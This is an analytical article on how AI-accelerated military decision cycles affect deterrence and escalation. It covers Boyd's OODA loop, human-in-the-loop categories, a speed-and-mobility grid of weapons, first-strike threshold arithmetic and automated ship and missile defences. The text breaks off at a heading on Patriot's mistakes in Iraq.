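# Decision speed in military AI and the risk of escalation

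## Decision cycles, deterrence and escalation

A decision cycle is the sequence in which a pilot, a headquarters or a machine senses something, interprets it, chooses a response and acts. Armed forces have tried for decades to complete this cycle faster than their opponents. Artificial intelligence (AI) has shortened it further, in some weapons to less time than a person needs to react. Deterrence analysts sort such systems by how fast they decide and whether they move. Most think faster cycles make a conflict harder to contain.

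### Boyd's loop

The usual model of a decision cycle comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who flew F-86 fighters in the Korean War. Boyd divided the cycle into observing, orienting, deciding and acting, hence the name "OODA loop". A pilot sees an aircraft, works out whose it is and what it is about to do, chooses a manoeuvre and flies it, then looks again because the manoeuvre has changed the situation. A slower pilot keeps responding to a position that the other aircraft has already left. In *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*, Raska (2025) recounts Boyd's observation that pilots who completed the cycle faster than their adversaries gained a decisive edge.

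Boyd published almost nothing and spread his ideas through briefings. He was using the term "OODA loop" by the mid-1970s, but according to Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, he still described a one-way sequence in 1989 and sketched the loop only in the 1990s. The finished diagram, printed in Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, is more complicated than a circle. Orientation is at its centre and includes culture, heredity, earlier experience, new information and analysis. Arrows marked "implicit guidance and control" run from orientation directly to observation and to action, so a practised pilot can act without a separate decision. Boyd labelled the decision a hypothesis and the action a test, which suggests that acting is partly a way to find out whether one's picture of the situation was right.

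Speed was therefore only part of the theory. Raska stresses that Boyd saw the main advantage in disrupting the opponent's orientation until confusion and mistrust led to defeat. The simpler lesson about speed spread more widely. Boyd's thinking shaped the US Army's AirLand Battle doctrine of 1982 and the Marine Corps manual *Warfighting*, and a book from Marine Corps University lists the armed forces of Denmark and Singapore among his admirers.

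The U.S. Marine Corps' *Warfighting* argues that speed relative to the enemy is what counts in war, because the faster side dictates the terms and the slower side has to respond. A force can gain an advantage by acting faster or by slowing the enemy down. The manual adds that nobody can keep up a high speed indefinitely, so fighting tends to alternate between fast and slow periods.

### Where AI enters the loop

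AI can be used at every step of the decision cycle. In observation, software on a drone or submarine picks out objects without waiting for an operator. Raska's examples include commercial drones that Ukrainian firms have modified to locate enemy positions without satellite navigation, and Ghost Shark, an Australian uncrewed submarine meant to detect and classify underwater threats. In orientation, software combines many streams of data into one picture. The French military uses AI to spot changes in infrastructure in Pléiades Neo satellite images, which used to take analysts hours.

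For the deciding step, Singapore's armed forces have been testing a command system that matches weapons to targets and proposes strike options. For the acting step, missile defences and electronic countermeasures already respond semi-automatically, and Raska expects machines to pass orders directly to one another under rules people wrote beforehand.

Most of these tools are decision-support systems, which analyse information or recommend actions while a person keeps the formal decision. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) traces them to the 1970s, when they ran on hand-built decision trees, and places their main contribution in the observe and orient steps. A commander may therefore keep the "decide" step entirely while software determines what there is to decide about. The Institute for National Strategic Studies, at the US National Defense University, describes orientation under these conditions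 as increasingly "machine-mediated".

American policy now explicitly calls for faster decision cycles. The Department of the Air Force (2026) assigns AI a role in each of Boyd's four steps and argues that threats have become too fast, too numerous and too complex for human operators to manage alone. The Department of War (2026), as the US Department of Defense has also been called since September 2025, goes further in its AI strategy, a memorandum from the Secretary. It states that "Speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". But much of the speed it demands is in bureaucratic processes rather than in decisions to attack. For example, it orders that the newest commercial models reach the forces within 30 days of their public release.

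### Three meanings of speed

The word "speed" covers at least three more things that bear on escalation, and they are easy to run together.

Decision speed is how quickly a person or machine gets from information to a choice. In DASH 3, a US Air Force experiment in 2025, operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked with software that drafted courses of action for a simulated battle. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the machines produced a plan in under a minute, while people typically took about 19 minutes. The organisers judged 97% of the best software's plans viable, against 48% of the human ones. The comparison somewhat favours the machines because it sets the best tool beside typical human performance. The times also cover only the drafting of options, and people still made the final choice.

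Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, once spoke of missiles coming in at Mach 6, or roughly two kilometres a second. At that speed, a missile first detected 60 kilometres away arrives in about half a minute.

Operational tempo is the rate at which a force keeps acting over hours and days. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Being Faster* gives the example of a repair team that returns a damaged vehicle to action overnight, which makes it faster, in its effect on the enemy, than a team that needs two days. The quicker repair lets the force do more in a week, even though its decisions and missiles are no faster.

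A weapon's speed can differ from the speed of the decisions about its use. A hypersonic missile may carry out a plan that a staff spent months preparing, and a drone slower than a car may select its target in a fraction of a second. The two speeds are linked in defence, where the speed of the attacker's weapon limits how long the defender has to decide.

### Deterrence and the kinds of escalation

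Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing an opponent that it would bring unacceptable harm in return (deterrence by punishment) or that it would fail (deterrence by denial). *Dangerous Thresholds* (Morgan, Mueller, Medeiros and colleagues, 2008), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US Air Force, advises backing threats of punishment with deterrence by denial, because an opponent with a great deal at stake will accept heavy punishment, or may doubt that the threat is serious.

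Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first. A crisis becomes unstable when one side fears its weapons will be destroyed if it waits, a pressure strategists call "use or lose". According to the RAND study, this pressure arises mainly in new nuclear powers, whose first small arsenals could not survive an attack.

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side considers significant. Significance is a matter of judgement, so the two sides may disagree about what counts as escalation. *Dangerous Thresholds* distinguishes three ways escalation can happen.

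In deliberate escalation, a leader knowingly crosses a line, as Germany did when it began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War to cripple the British war economy. In inadvertent escalation, a leader acts deliberately but does not expect the other side to see the act as crossing a line. In 1950, United Nations forces drove north through Korea, dismissing the possibility of Chinese intervention, and China entered the war. Accidental escalation starts with something the leaders in charge did not intend, as when German bombers hit London by mistake on 24 August 1940 and the Royal Air Force bombed Berlin the following night.

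Each kind of escalation calls for a different remedy. Threats can deter a government from escalating deliberately, but not one that does not realise it is escalating. That government needs to learn which actions the other side will not tolerate, and this can be difficult. In 1950 Beijing tried to signal its intentions, but too subtly for Washington to understand. Historians long believed that China entered the Korean War because UN forces approached the Yalu River, on its border, until work on Chinese records pointed to their crossing of the 38th parallel, far to the south. To prevent accidental escalation, the RAND study recommends training, clear rules of engagement and firm command.

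These categories can also interact. In the 1980s, the political scientist Barry Posen warned that NATO might hit Soviet early-warning radars and missile submarines even in a purely conventional campaign. Moscow might then have feared a disabling nuclear strike and considered using its own nuclear weapons while it still could. The escalation would have been inadvertent and caused by a loss of crisis stability.

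Escalation control is the ability of leaders to limit, pause or end a conflict once it has begun. RAND researchers prefer the term "management" because any party can escalate, so none is in control in the ordinary sense. They also distrust the popular image of an escalation ladder, because people do not climb ladders by accident. They compare escalation to climbing down a dangerous ravine, where a careful party may descend on purpose and still slip. *Dancing with the Bear* (Morgan, 2012) describes the aim as "keeping limited wars limited".

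*Wars Are Not Accidents*, an essay from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Center for International Studies, argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few wars in history have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. This is a good reason not to be alarmed by every collision at sea or in the air. But inadvertent escalation in the RAND sense can still happen, because it can result from authorised decisions. Policymakers authorised both the advance into North Korea and the Chinese response.

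### People in, on and out of the loop

Discussions of military AI usually classify human control by where a person stands in relation to the decision cycle, or "loop". With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks unless a supervisor stops it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. The term "autonomous weapon system" covers the last two arrangements, because a supervised weapon also selects its own targets.

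American policy defines a human "in the loop" slightly differently. Under the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, last updated in January 2023, a human counts as in the loop if an operator selected the target or a specific group of targets. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that this includes "fire and forget" missiles, which nobody steers after launch. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require manual control of any weapon. That judgement can concern where, when and why to use a weapon.

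Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, reports that the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, considers the three positions misleading because a single system can divide tasks between human and machine in several ways at once. An aircraft may navigate by itself, leave the choice of target to a pilot and change that division halfway through a mission. The objection is fair, but the three positions remain the common vocabulary and work well enough for describing who can stop a particular shot.

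Human review time is the time a person has to check a machine's proposal or action while it can still be stopped. A veto is useful only if that time is longer than the person needs to notice the alert, understand it, judge it and press the switch. Pressing a button in response to an expected flash takes roughly a quarter of a second, but judging whether a mark on a radar screen is a missile or an airliner takes far longer. If a system fires two seconds after announcing a target and its supervisor needs five seconds to form a view, the supervisor can still veto shots, but only blindly, by stopping all of them or none.

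Leys concludes that in defence against fast missiles, the ship may be lost if the weapon waits for a person's approval, which is why the Phalanx close-in gun has an automatic mode. But when the weapon fires without waiting, the person supervising it ("on the loop") becomes "at best irrelevant", because changing their role from approving to supervising does not give them any more time.

The volume of options can also use up review time. In DASH 2, an earlier experiment in the same Air Force series, two companies' software each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the Department of War. A person checking all of one company's output as it appeared would have had less than 0.6 seconds for each solution. In practice, someone would review a short list, probably one drawn up by software. That filtering matters because in one case only 70% of the recommendations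 were valid, though a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised that to more than 90%.

Machines can speed up military decisions without shortening the review. If the situation allows, staff can take an hour to review a plan that a machine drafted in 50 seconds. They have less time when a weapon is incoming, more targets are waiting or a commander is impatient.

One way to reconcile human control with speed is to move the human decision earlier. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) argues that direct human control inside the decision cycle cancels the speed that armies want from AI. It proposes that people command the mission instead of controlling each action, and leave execution to the lowest possible level. Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, likewise organises human involvement around certification, authority, restriction and accountability. Both approaches require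 people to foresee the situations in which the weapon will act.

### Prediction followed by action

*Untying the OODA Loop* (White, 2026), an essay published by the US Army War College in November 2026, argues that this shift is changing the decision cycle itself. It describes three stages. First, observing and orienting merge into recognition. The F-35 fighter, for example, combines data from its sensors and data links into one picture on the pilot's visor. Recognition then becomes anticipation, as when software uses terrain, supply routes and past movements to estimate where an enemy will dig in days later. Finally, anticipation and decision merge into prediction. The system calculates one outcome and a confidence score, then acts once the score passes a threshold. A person sets the threshold beforehand but makes no decision at the moment of action.

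White describes a "predict-act" approach and thinks it replaces the logic of Boyd's observe-orient-decide-act cycle. Boyd's pilot won by completing the cycle sooner than the opponent, whereas a predict-act system is meant to act before the opponent has done anything. The system can forecast events without identifying their causes.

The examples support the first half of this claim better than the second. White's clearest fielded cases are air and missile defences, which predict the path of an object already in flight, mostly from physics. Forecasting a hostile commander's next move is a different problem, and the planning tools White cites for it still mostly give a person options, though White sees commanders moving towards approving such options in advance.

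Readers of the essay objected that White had oversimplified Boyd's loop before calling it flat. One reply argued that recognition, as White describes it, is only better observation, whereas orientation includes noticing what should be present but is missing, and being willing to discard one's own picture of the situation. Software that merges observation and orientation may skip that work rather than speed it up. Boyd's diagram indirectly supports the point, because it already contains a path to action that bypasses explicit decision. The absence of a "decide" step is therefore not new, but a trained model now supplies the orientation behind the action instead of a trained person.

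White's remedy is to put "humans-before the-loop". Commanders would set the required confidence level themselves, close to certainty in an ambiguous crisis and lower in a fast defensive fight. They would also have specialist teams try to fool their own systems. The same reply questioned what a confidence score measures. The score depends on training data, labels and assumptions about the enemy that people chose months or years before deployment, so a commander who raises the threshold from 90% to 99% still relies on all of them.

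## Sorting systems by speed and mobility

The danger of a short decision cycle depends partly on what the weapon can reach. A sentry gun that fires within a second of detecting movement can hit only what comes into its range, whereas a drone with the same reaction time can cross a border. Analysts of escalation consider both speed and mobility, but usually in separate arguments.

### A grid of speed and mobility

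In the grid below, a cycle is fast if the system can go from detection to firing before a person could review the target, and slow if people have time to do so. A fixed system defends or operates from one place, while a mobile system can move itself towards an opponent or through disputed areas.

| | Fixed | Mobile |
|---|---|---|
| Fast cycle | Super aEgis II, a South Korean robotic sentry gun; a Patriot air-defence battery in automatic mode. Usual worry: accidental escalation, when the weapon fires on something harmless that comes into range. | Harpy, an Israeli drone that dives onto radars; uncrewed combat aircraft with authority to open fire. Usual worry: surprise attack, and clashes that spread before leaders know of them. |
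| Slow cycle | A nuclear missile in a silo; an early-warning radar whose crew assesses each alarm. Usual worry: "use or lose" pressure, because the opponent knows where to aim. | A ballistic-missile submarine; a remotely piloted Reaper drone. Usually the least worrying cell: people have time to decide, and the submarine can survive a first strike. |

The grid combines ideas from different works and is not an established typology. Its examples of automated weapons largely follow Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They found that nearly all the weapons then able to find and attack targets by themselves were defensive. People supervised these weapons and intended them to fire autonomously only when an attack left too little time for a human response. The only known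 offensive exception was loitering weapons, such as Harpy, which circle until a target appears. People still set the area, flying time and type of target in advance. The fast and mobile cell therefore contained few existing weapons in 2017, although many were planned.

The emphasis on speed draws heavily on *When Speed Kills* (Horowitz, 2019), which examines how two characteristics of autonomous weapons, faster operations and less human control over battlefield choices, might affect deterrence and escalation. Mobility is not one of the two, but other writers give reasons to treat it separately.

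One reason is that mobile systems encounter more unexpected situations. Altmann and Sauer (2017) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* that existing automatic defences are stationary or mounted on ships and trailers, fire at objects rather than people, and repeat pre-programmed actions in fairly orderly surroundings. The autonomous weapons they expect to follow would operate for long periods in open, changing environments, against inhabited vehicles and individuals. This is harder for the software, and Boulanin and Verbruggen report that automatic target recognition gets rapidly worse in cluttered scenes and bad weather.

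Mobility also affects how an opponent interprets a weapon. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that a state can make itself safer without threatening its neighbours if defensive weapons are distinguishable from offensive ones. A gun that cannot leave its post is easier to recognise as defensive than an uncrewed aircraft that can both escort convoys and bomb airfields.

Published classifications mostly use criteria other than speed and mobility. UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, divides the dangers of military AI into faults in the technology and risks to international security, such as miscalculation. RAND researchers have sorted forces by whether people or machines make the decisions. *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) has the closest published two-by-two grid, but its axes are how predictably a weapon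 behaves and how well its owner has communicated this to the opponent.

### The case that faster is riskier

The argument that faster decision cycles make conflict more dangerous rests on five premises:

1. A shorter cycle leaves less time to check whether the information is correct.
2. Once a machine acts faster than a person can judge, the person's veto loses its value.
3. Opposing machines can react to each other and escalate before anyone intervenes.
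4. If a fast attack could settle a war before the victim responds, both sides have more reason to strike first.
5. When one side automates, its rivals feel pressure to do the same, which shortens everyone's cycles.

These are separate reasons for the same conclusion, so the argument can hold even if one of them is wrong. The reasons involving checking, vetoes and machine feedback depend on decision speed, whereas the pressure to strike first comes mostly from fast weapons and a high operational tempo.

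In *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, the political scientist James Johnson argues that, other things being equal, more automation combined with less human decision-making will probably raise the risk of inadvertent escalation, because shorter timelines leave less room to calm a situation down. Johnson concedes that the debate is largely speculative, since nobody has yet seen how AI affects deterrence between nuclear powers.

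Ordinary experience supports the premise about checking more than it supports the others. Leys (2020), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, recalls an American warning system that mistook a flock of geese for a Soviet missile launch, in a case where somebody had time to doubt the warning. A sailor facing a salvo of missiles may not have that time. Leys adds that training can make the problem worse, because armed forces want their people to trust the machines they fight beside. Psychologists call such excessive trust automation bias. A person may defer to the computer because its output looks scientific, or because overruling it and being wrong would be hard to explain afterwards.

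Time pressure makes this more likely. Drawing on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, intuitive judgement and slower deliberation, Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that time pressure pushes people towards the quick kind. In Horowitz's view, the combination of speed and misplaced confidence in an algorithm distinguishes AI from other technologies that accelerate war, such as hypersonic missiles.

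But faster machines do not necessarily leave people less time to decide. That depends on who gets the time the machines save. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, note that autonomous systems could also give leaders more time, and that a better picture of what the opponent is doing could prevent miscalculation.

Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, worries that losing the veto affects how a war ends as well as how it begins. In an interview with Rodriguez, he said combat could reach a tipping point where it becomes too fast for people to respond. He asked how anyone would control escalation in such a war or end it, and said, "We don't have good answers for that."

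An old counter-argument holds that losing the veto can strengthen deterrence. The economist and strategist Thomas Schelling imagined a "little black box" that would retaliate automatically if provoked. An essay in War on the Rocks explains that such a device removes any doubt about whether a human leader would carry out the threat. Schelling argued that the more automatic the response, "the less incentive the enemy has to test my intentions". An opponent who knows that nobody can stop the machine gains nothing by trying to frighten leaders into backing down.

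This works only if the box functions as advertised and the opponent knows it, which are the two conditions in Sacks's grid. Sacks imagines a naval blockade by uncrewed ships that will attack any vessel crossing a set line. If the ships behave predictably and the approaching fleet knows this, the line acts as a tripwire, and Sacks considers this the most stable case. If the ships are unreliable but the fleet believes otherwise, the blockade is a bluff that lasts until somebody finds out. If the ships are reliable but their owner has tested them in secret, the fleet has to guess how they will behave. If the ships are unpredictable and the fleet knows little about them, neither side can tell what will happen if the fleet crosses the line. Sacks therefore recommends testing such weapons openly, although armed forces have reasons to keep their capabilities secret.

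A perfectly reliable tripwire will fire even on a ship that crosses the line because of a storm or a navigational error. Schelling's argument does not remove this weakness, which comes from the reliability itself. The case for automatic retaliation is strongest when an opponent weighs the consequences of crossing and weakest when the crossing is accidental.

### Pressure on rivals to automate

Machine feedback, which the 2010 stock market crash illustrates, requires automated systems on both sides. The premise about rivals explains how both sides might acquire them.

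In March 2016, Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said the United States would not let machines decide to kill and would delegate authority to them only in areas that move faster than humans can react, such as cyber or electronic warfare. But he added that it might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are" and would then have to decide how to compete. Altmann and Sauer, who quote these remarks, see a race for speed that participants may be unable to leave. A remotely controlled drone has to wait for a signal to travel to its operator and back, so an autonomous drone has an advantage in a dogfight. Each side also has to guess how much the other has automated, and cautious planners will lean toward a high estimate.

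Automation may then create reasons for more automation. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes a loop in which AI speeds up war, people find it harder to keep up, and armies respond by giving more decisions to AI. The loop ends in a battlefield that people can no longer assess, which some Chinese scholars call a "battlefield singularity".

There is some evidence that rivals are reacting to each other. Boulanin and Verbruggen observe that the United States made autonomy central to its military planning, and that this seems to have prompted responses from Russia and China. The Department of War has also made "Speed wins" a matter of policy.

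However, much existing automation is a response to the speed of incoming weapons. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2015) told a United Nations meeting that at least 30 countries already had defensive weapons with supervised autonomous modes. These countries would have needed such defences against missiles and rockets even if opposing commanders had made every decision without computers. An adversary's faster decision-making matters more for weapons that move and attack.

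Armed forces also have reasons to hold back. Boulanin and Verbruggen list distrust of the technology among military personnel, legal duties to keep some human control, and the difficulty of testing systems that learn. Horowitz adds in a 2026 article that leaders dislike limiting their own options in a crisis, and that militaries want systems that work, which rules out weapons with serious safety flaws. These reasons are strongest for nuclear weapons and weaker for cheap drones, where a mistake does less harm and the competitive advantage may be large.

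The phrase "arms race" may also be too simple. *The geopolitics of AI-driven arms races* (Eslami, Vieira and colleagues, 2025) describes several overlapping competitions, including in air warfare, cyber operations and nuclear deterrence, rather than one race for AI. A country could automate its network defences quickly without automating its bombers. On this view, the pressure to automate is real but varies from one area to another, and a general increase in military AI spending is poor evidence that any particular decision has moved from a person to a machine.

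### When striking first pays

Schelling also gave the classic account of how fear of an attack can cause one. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), a householder with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other is thinking the same thing. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

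A simple calculation, with purely illustrative numbers, shows how much fear it takes. Suppose a government expects a war to cost it 40 if it strikes first and 100 if the opponent does. Peace costs nothing. If the government believes that the opponent will attack with probability *p*, waiting has an expected cost of 100*p*, while striking costs 40 for certain. Striking first is cheaper when 100*p* is greater than 40, so when *p* is above 0.4. In general:

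threshold = cost of striking first ÷ cost of being struck first

A lower threshold means that less suspicion is enough to start a war.

| Illustrative case | Cost of striking first | Cost of being struck first | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 100 | 0.40 |
| The opponent's attacks become faster | 40 | 160 | 0.25 |
| The government's own forces become mobile and survive | 40 | 50 | 0.80 |
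| The opponent's forces become mobile and survive | 80 | 100 | 0.80 |

A government might put the chance of attack at 30%. In the baseline case, its expected loss is 30 if it waits and 40 if it strikes, so it waits. If faster attacks would destroy more of its forces before it could respond, the expected loss from waiting rises to 48, and the government would do better to strike, even though it is no more suspicious than before. If its forces are mobile and would survive an attack, the expected loss from waiting is only 15.

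Schelling's reciprocal fear makes the middle case worse than it looks. The opponent can do the same calculation and see that a 30% suspicion is now enough to make the government strike. The opponent then has more reason to expect an attack, and so more reason to launch one, which means the government should raise its estimate above 30%. This can happen even if neither side has become more hostile.

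Speed and mobility therefore matter through their effect on the two costs, and neither is dangerous or safe in itself. Decision speed does not appear in the formula. A quick decision cycle lowers the threshold if it makes a surprise attack more destructive, and raises it if it helps a defence stop one. Suppose fast automatic defences shoot down enough incoming missiles to reduce the cost of being struck first from 100 to 60. The threshold then rises from 0.40 to about 0.67, so the government can be more patient.

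The same defence can have the opposite effect if it also protects a government that attacks. After a successful first strike, the victim has few missiles left to retaliate with, and the defence may stop most of them. If this cuts the expected loss from striking first from 40 to 20, the threshold becomes 20 ÷ 60, or about 0.33, which is lower than without the defence. This was one reason to worry about missile defence during the Cold War. Altmann and Sauer list missile defence and missiles with several independently aimed warheads as sources of instability, and say that fears of accidental nuclear war influenced the decisions to limit both.

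Mobility has a similar complication, because it helps only while the opponent cannot find the force. Horowitz's 2026 article describes how drones and software could together track mobile missile launchers almost in real time, and how sensors in narrow sea passages, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect submarines in transit. In the illustration, when a government loses confidence in its mobile forces, its loss from being struck first rises from 50 back towards 100, and its threshold falls from 0.80 towards 0.40. Surveillance can have this effect without any change in the government's own weapons or decisions, so a slow, unarmed surveillance system can be more destabilising than a fast gun.

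Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto (2025), in *Deterring or Spiralling?*, list five ways to protect the ability to retaliate: having more weapons than an enemy can destroy, hiding them, moving them, hardening their silos, and delegating control so that more people or machines can order a launch. The first four reduce the damage from a surprise attack without changing the decision cycle, so a state that can hide its missiles has less need to delegate. Delegation protects retaliation by making the decision easier, which brings back the problems of poor checking and a weak veto.

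This fits Horowitz's main conclusion in 2026 that states have little reason to take dangerous risks with AI if they are confident their nuclear forces would survive an attack, while states that fear a disabling strike may accept automation, or postures such as launching on warning, that they would otherwise avoid. If so, fast decision cycles result partly from vulnerable forces as well as causing instability, and urging a vulnerable state to slow down will achieve little unless its forces become more likely to survive an attack.

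The calculation assumes that a government can estimate how bad each outcome would be, that it must choose once, and that its choice does not affect the chance of being attacked. Real governments can often wait a day and learn more, or open negotiations. Most leaders would also be extremely reluctant to start a nuclear war just because they put the chance of an attack at 26% and the threshold was 25%. The formula is better at showing the direction of a change than at predicting what a government will do.

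Sorting systems by speed and mobility does capture one definition of instability well. In 1985 the US Office of Technology Assessment, quoted by Altmann and Sauer, called weapons destabilising if in a crisis they add significant incentives to attack, and particularly to attack quickly, before there is time to collect reliable information. A government under pressure to strike first is therefore also under pressure to act on unchecked information, including false alarms.

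### Systems that do not fit the grid

Many systems can change cells, so it makes more sense to classify each operating mode than the system as a whole. The Phalanx gun, for example, can fire automatically or only when its crew decides to, so its speed depends on the mode in use. The Institute for National Strategic Studies expects commanders to deliberately change the human's place in the loop as a conflict develops, while still requiring human approval for decisions that commit a country to a fight.

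An opponent often cannot tell whether a system is under human control or operating automatically. Altmann and Sauer observe that autonomy is a matter of software, so a remotely controlled combat drone and an autonomous one may look identical on a runway. A cautious adversary would plan for the faster, automatic mode even if the owner never uses it. The pressure on rivals to automate would then depend on what the system could do, and a promise to keep people in the loop would not reassure rivals who cannot verify it. A visible switch to automatic operation, however, can serve as a threat. Sacks notes that it signals resolve because humans no longer decide whether to fire.

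Systems are just as hard to sort by mobility. Phalanx is bolted to the deck and only defends the ship, but the ship can sail into disputed waters. Active protection systems, which shoot down rockets aimed at a tank, travel wherever the tank goes. Altmann and Sauer group ship and trailer defences with stationary ones, which is reasonable for comparing how complicated the weapons' tasks are. Where the platform goes matters more for escalation, because a Phalanx passing a rival's coast is much more likely to start a crisis than one in its home port, even though both run the same software.

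A stationary system can also contain a mobile weapon. Leys describes the American CAPTOR mine, which stays in place underwater until it recognises the sound of an enemy ship, then releases a torpedo. A road-mobile missile launcher, by contrast, moves to avoid being found, seldom to get closer to an opponent. "Mobile" therefore covers two abilities with opposite effects on stability, and a submarine has both. The ability to approach an opponent can make a surprise attack on that opponent more destructive, while the ability to hide makes a surprise attack by the opponent less worthwhile.

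Mobility hardly applies to software. A decision-support program that recommends targets has no position worth recording, although the aircraft that act on its advice do.

Cyber systems are the hardest to place. They act in fractions of a second, and Work named them as a case where the United States would delegate authority to machines. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* gives the example of MonsterMind, a program that, according to a 2014 leak, the US National Security Agency was developing to detect and block attacks on American infrastructure automatically. For such a program, the closest equivalent of mobility is whether it acts only inside its owner's networks or also in other people's. Blocking hostile traffic at the edge of one's own network is like using a sentry gun, while automatically retaliating against the computer that seems to have sent the traffic is like sending a drone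 across a frontier. Retaliation has the added danger that the computer may belong to someone who knows nothing about the attack, such as a hospital in a third country.

Finally, whether a decision is fast enough depends on the deadline. Altmann and Sauer give 10 to 30 minutes as the time enemy nuclear warheads would take to arrive. A staff that needs eight minutes to assess a warning would have 22 minutes to spare if the warheads took 30 minutes, but only two if they took 10. The silo therefore belongs in the grid's slow row only in peacetime. In an attack, the people who control it might have less time to decide, relative to what they need, than a sentry gun's supervisor has on a quiet night.

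Even one system usually has several deadlines. *Analysis of OODA Loop based on Adversarial for Complex Game Environments* (2022) describes decision cycles as nested, with short loops inside longer ones, and gives the fire-control loop of a close-range weapon as the smallest. On a warship, the gun's loop may take seconds, the captain's decision to switch it to automatic several minutes, and the government's decision to send the ship perhaps a week. The word "fast" describes only the gun's loop. The government's decision determines whether the gun will ever face an unidentified aircraft near a hostile coast, and a week is enough time to review that decision carefully.

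## Ship and missile defences

Air defences are the oldest weapons that can act faster than their crews can judge. They belong in the fast, fixed cell of the grid. Bell Laboratories and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed the first automatic one, the Mark 56, during the Second World War. In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen counted at least 89 countries with automatic or semi-automatic air defences. Crews have used them in combat for decades, so there is a record of what happens when people have seconds or minutes to check a machine.

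### How the systems fire

Phalanx is a warship's last defence, a six-barrelled gun with its own radars. In automatic mode it works as follows:

1. A search radar scans around the ship and detects a moving object.
2. The computer checks whether the object is approaching, whether its predicted path would hit the ship, and whether its speed falls within set limits, which the crew can adjust.
3. If the object meets all three tests, a second radar tracks it and the computer works out where to aim.
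4. The gun fires about 75 rounds a second. The radar follows the outgoing rounds as well as the target, and the computer corrects the aim to close the gap between them.
5. When the target breaks up or turns away, the gun stops and the search resumes.

None of these steps identifies the object. Many larger air defences carry "identification friend or foe" (IFF) equipment, which sends a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. Boulanin and Verbruggen note that IFF is uncommon on close-in guns. In the 1991 Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri released a cloud of metal strips to decoy an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at the cloud, and several rounds hit the Missouri.

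Aegis links a ship's radars, computers and missiles. The crew can control each engagement, or write rules in advance that let the computer carry out more of the steps, up to launching a missile by itself. Crews reserve the fully automatic mode for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles.

Patriot is a land-based US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its radar detects an object, its computer classifies it, and the operators add what they know from other sources. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes, the operator can abort the missile in flight.

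*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American defence against Soviet nuclear missiles. Safeguard would have operated at the edge of space, where few friendly aircraft could get in the way, and in a nuclear war, when almost any risk was acceptable. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there are more aircraft. When the Army introduced it in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in 1991 because Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too quickly for people to manage every step. Hawley, a psychologist who had worked with air defences for more than 35 years, thinks the experience left the Army trusting the automatic mode far too much.

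### The time budget

The case for letting a machine fire rests on simple geometry. A ship's radar cannot detect a missile skimming the sea until the missile comes over the horizon. With heights in metres, and allowing for the slight bending of radar waves, the distance in kilometres is roughly:

distance = 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

A radar 20 metres up can therefore first detect a missile flying at 5 metres when it is about 27.6 kilometres away. At 680 metres a second, or about twice the speed of sound, the missile arrives 41 seconds later. The crew can use only part of that time. The deductions from that time below are illustrative, and assume that the crew wants to hit the missile at least 8 kilometres away with an interceptor that averages 1,000 metres a second.

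| Use of the time | Seconds |
|---|---|
| From the horizon to the ship | 41 |
| Radar confirms the track and the computer plans a shot | −5 |
| Interceptor flies out 8 km | −8 |
| Margin for the missile's last 8 km | −12 |
| Left for people | 16 |

Sixteen seconds is enough to approve an expected shot, but it is very little time to find out whether the object is something other than a missile. If the captain wants to see whether the first interceptor hits before launching another, there is no time left to decide. With three seconds allowed for checking the result, the first interceptor would have to launch about two seconds after the missile appeared, while the radar was still confirming the track.

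A missile flying at 300 metres a second would leave people about 52 seconds under the same assumptions. Doubling the radar's height to 40 metres adds only 11 seconds for the faster missile, but a radar on an aircraft 9,000 metres above the ship has a horizon about 400 kilometres away, which gives nearly ten minutes' warning. The aircraft needs a powerful enough radar and a reliable link to the ship, but a navy that can provide both has less reason to take people out of the decision.

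A tank's active protection system reacts too quickly for the crew to supervise each shot, though they can switch it off. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite a report that a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds could stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy launched it from at least 400 metres away. Some newer systems react in less than a millisecond. American policy exempts supervised defences of crewed vehicles and fixed sites from the senior review required for other autonomous weapons, largely because attacks on them leave so little time to respond.

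### Patriot's mistakes in Iraq

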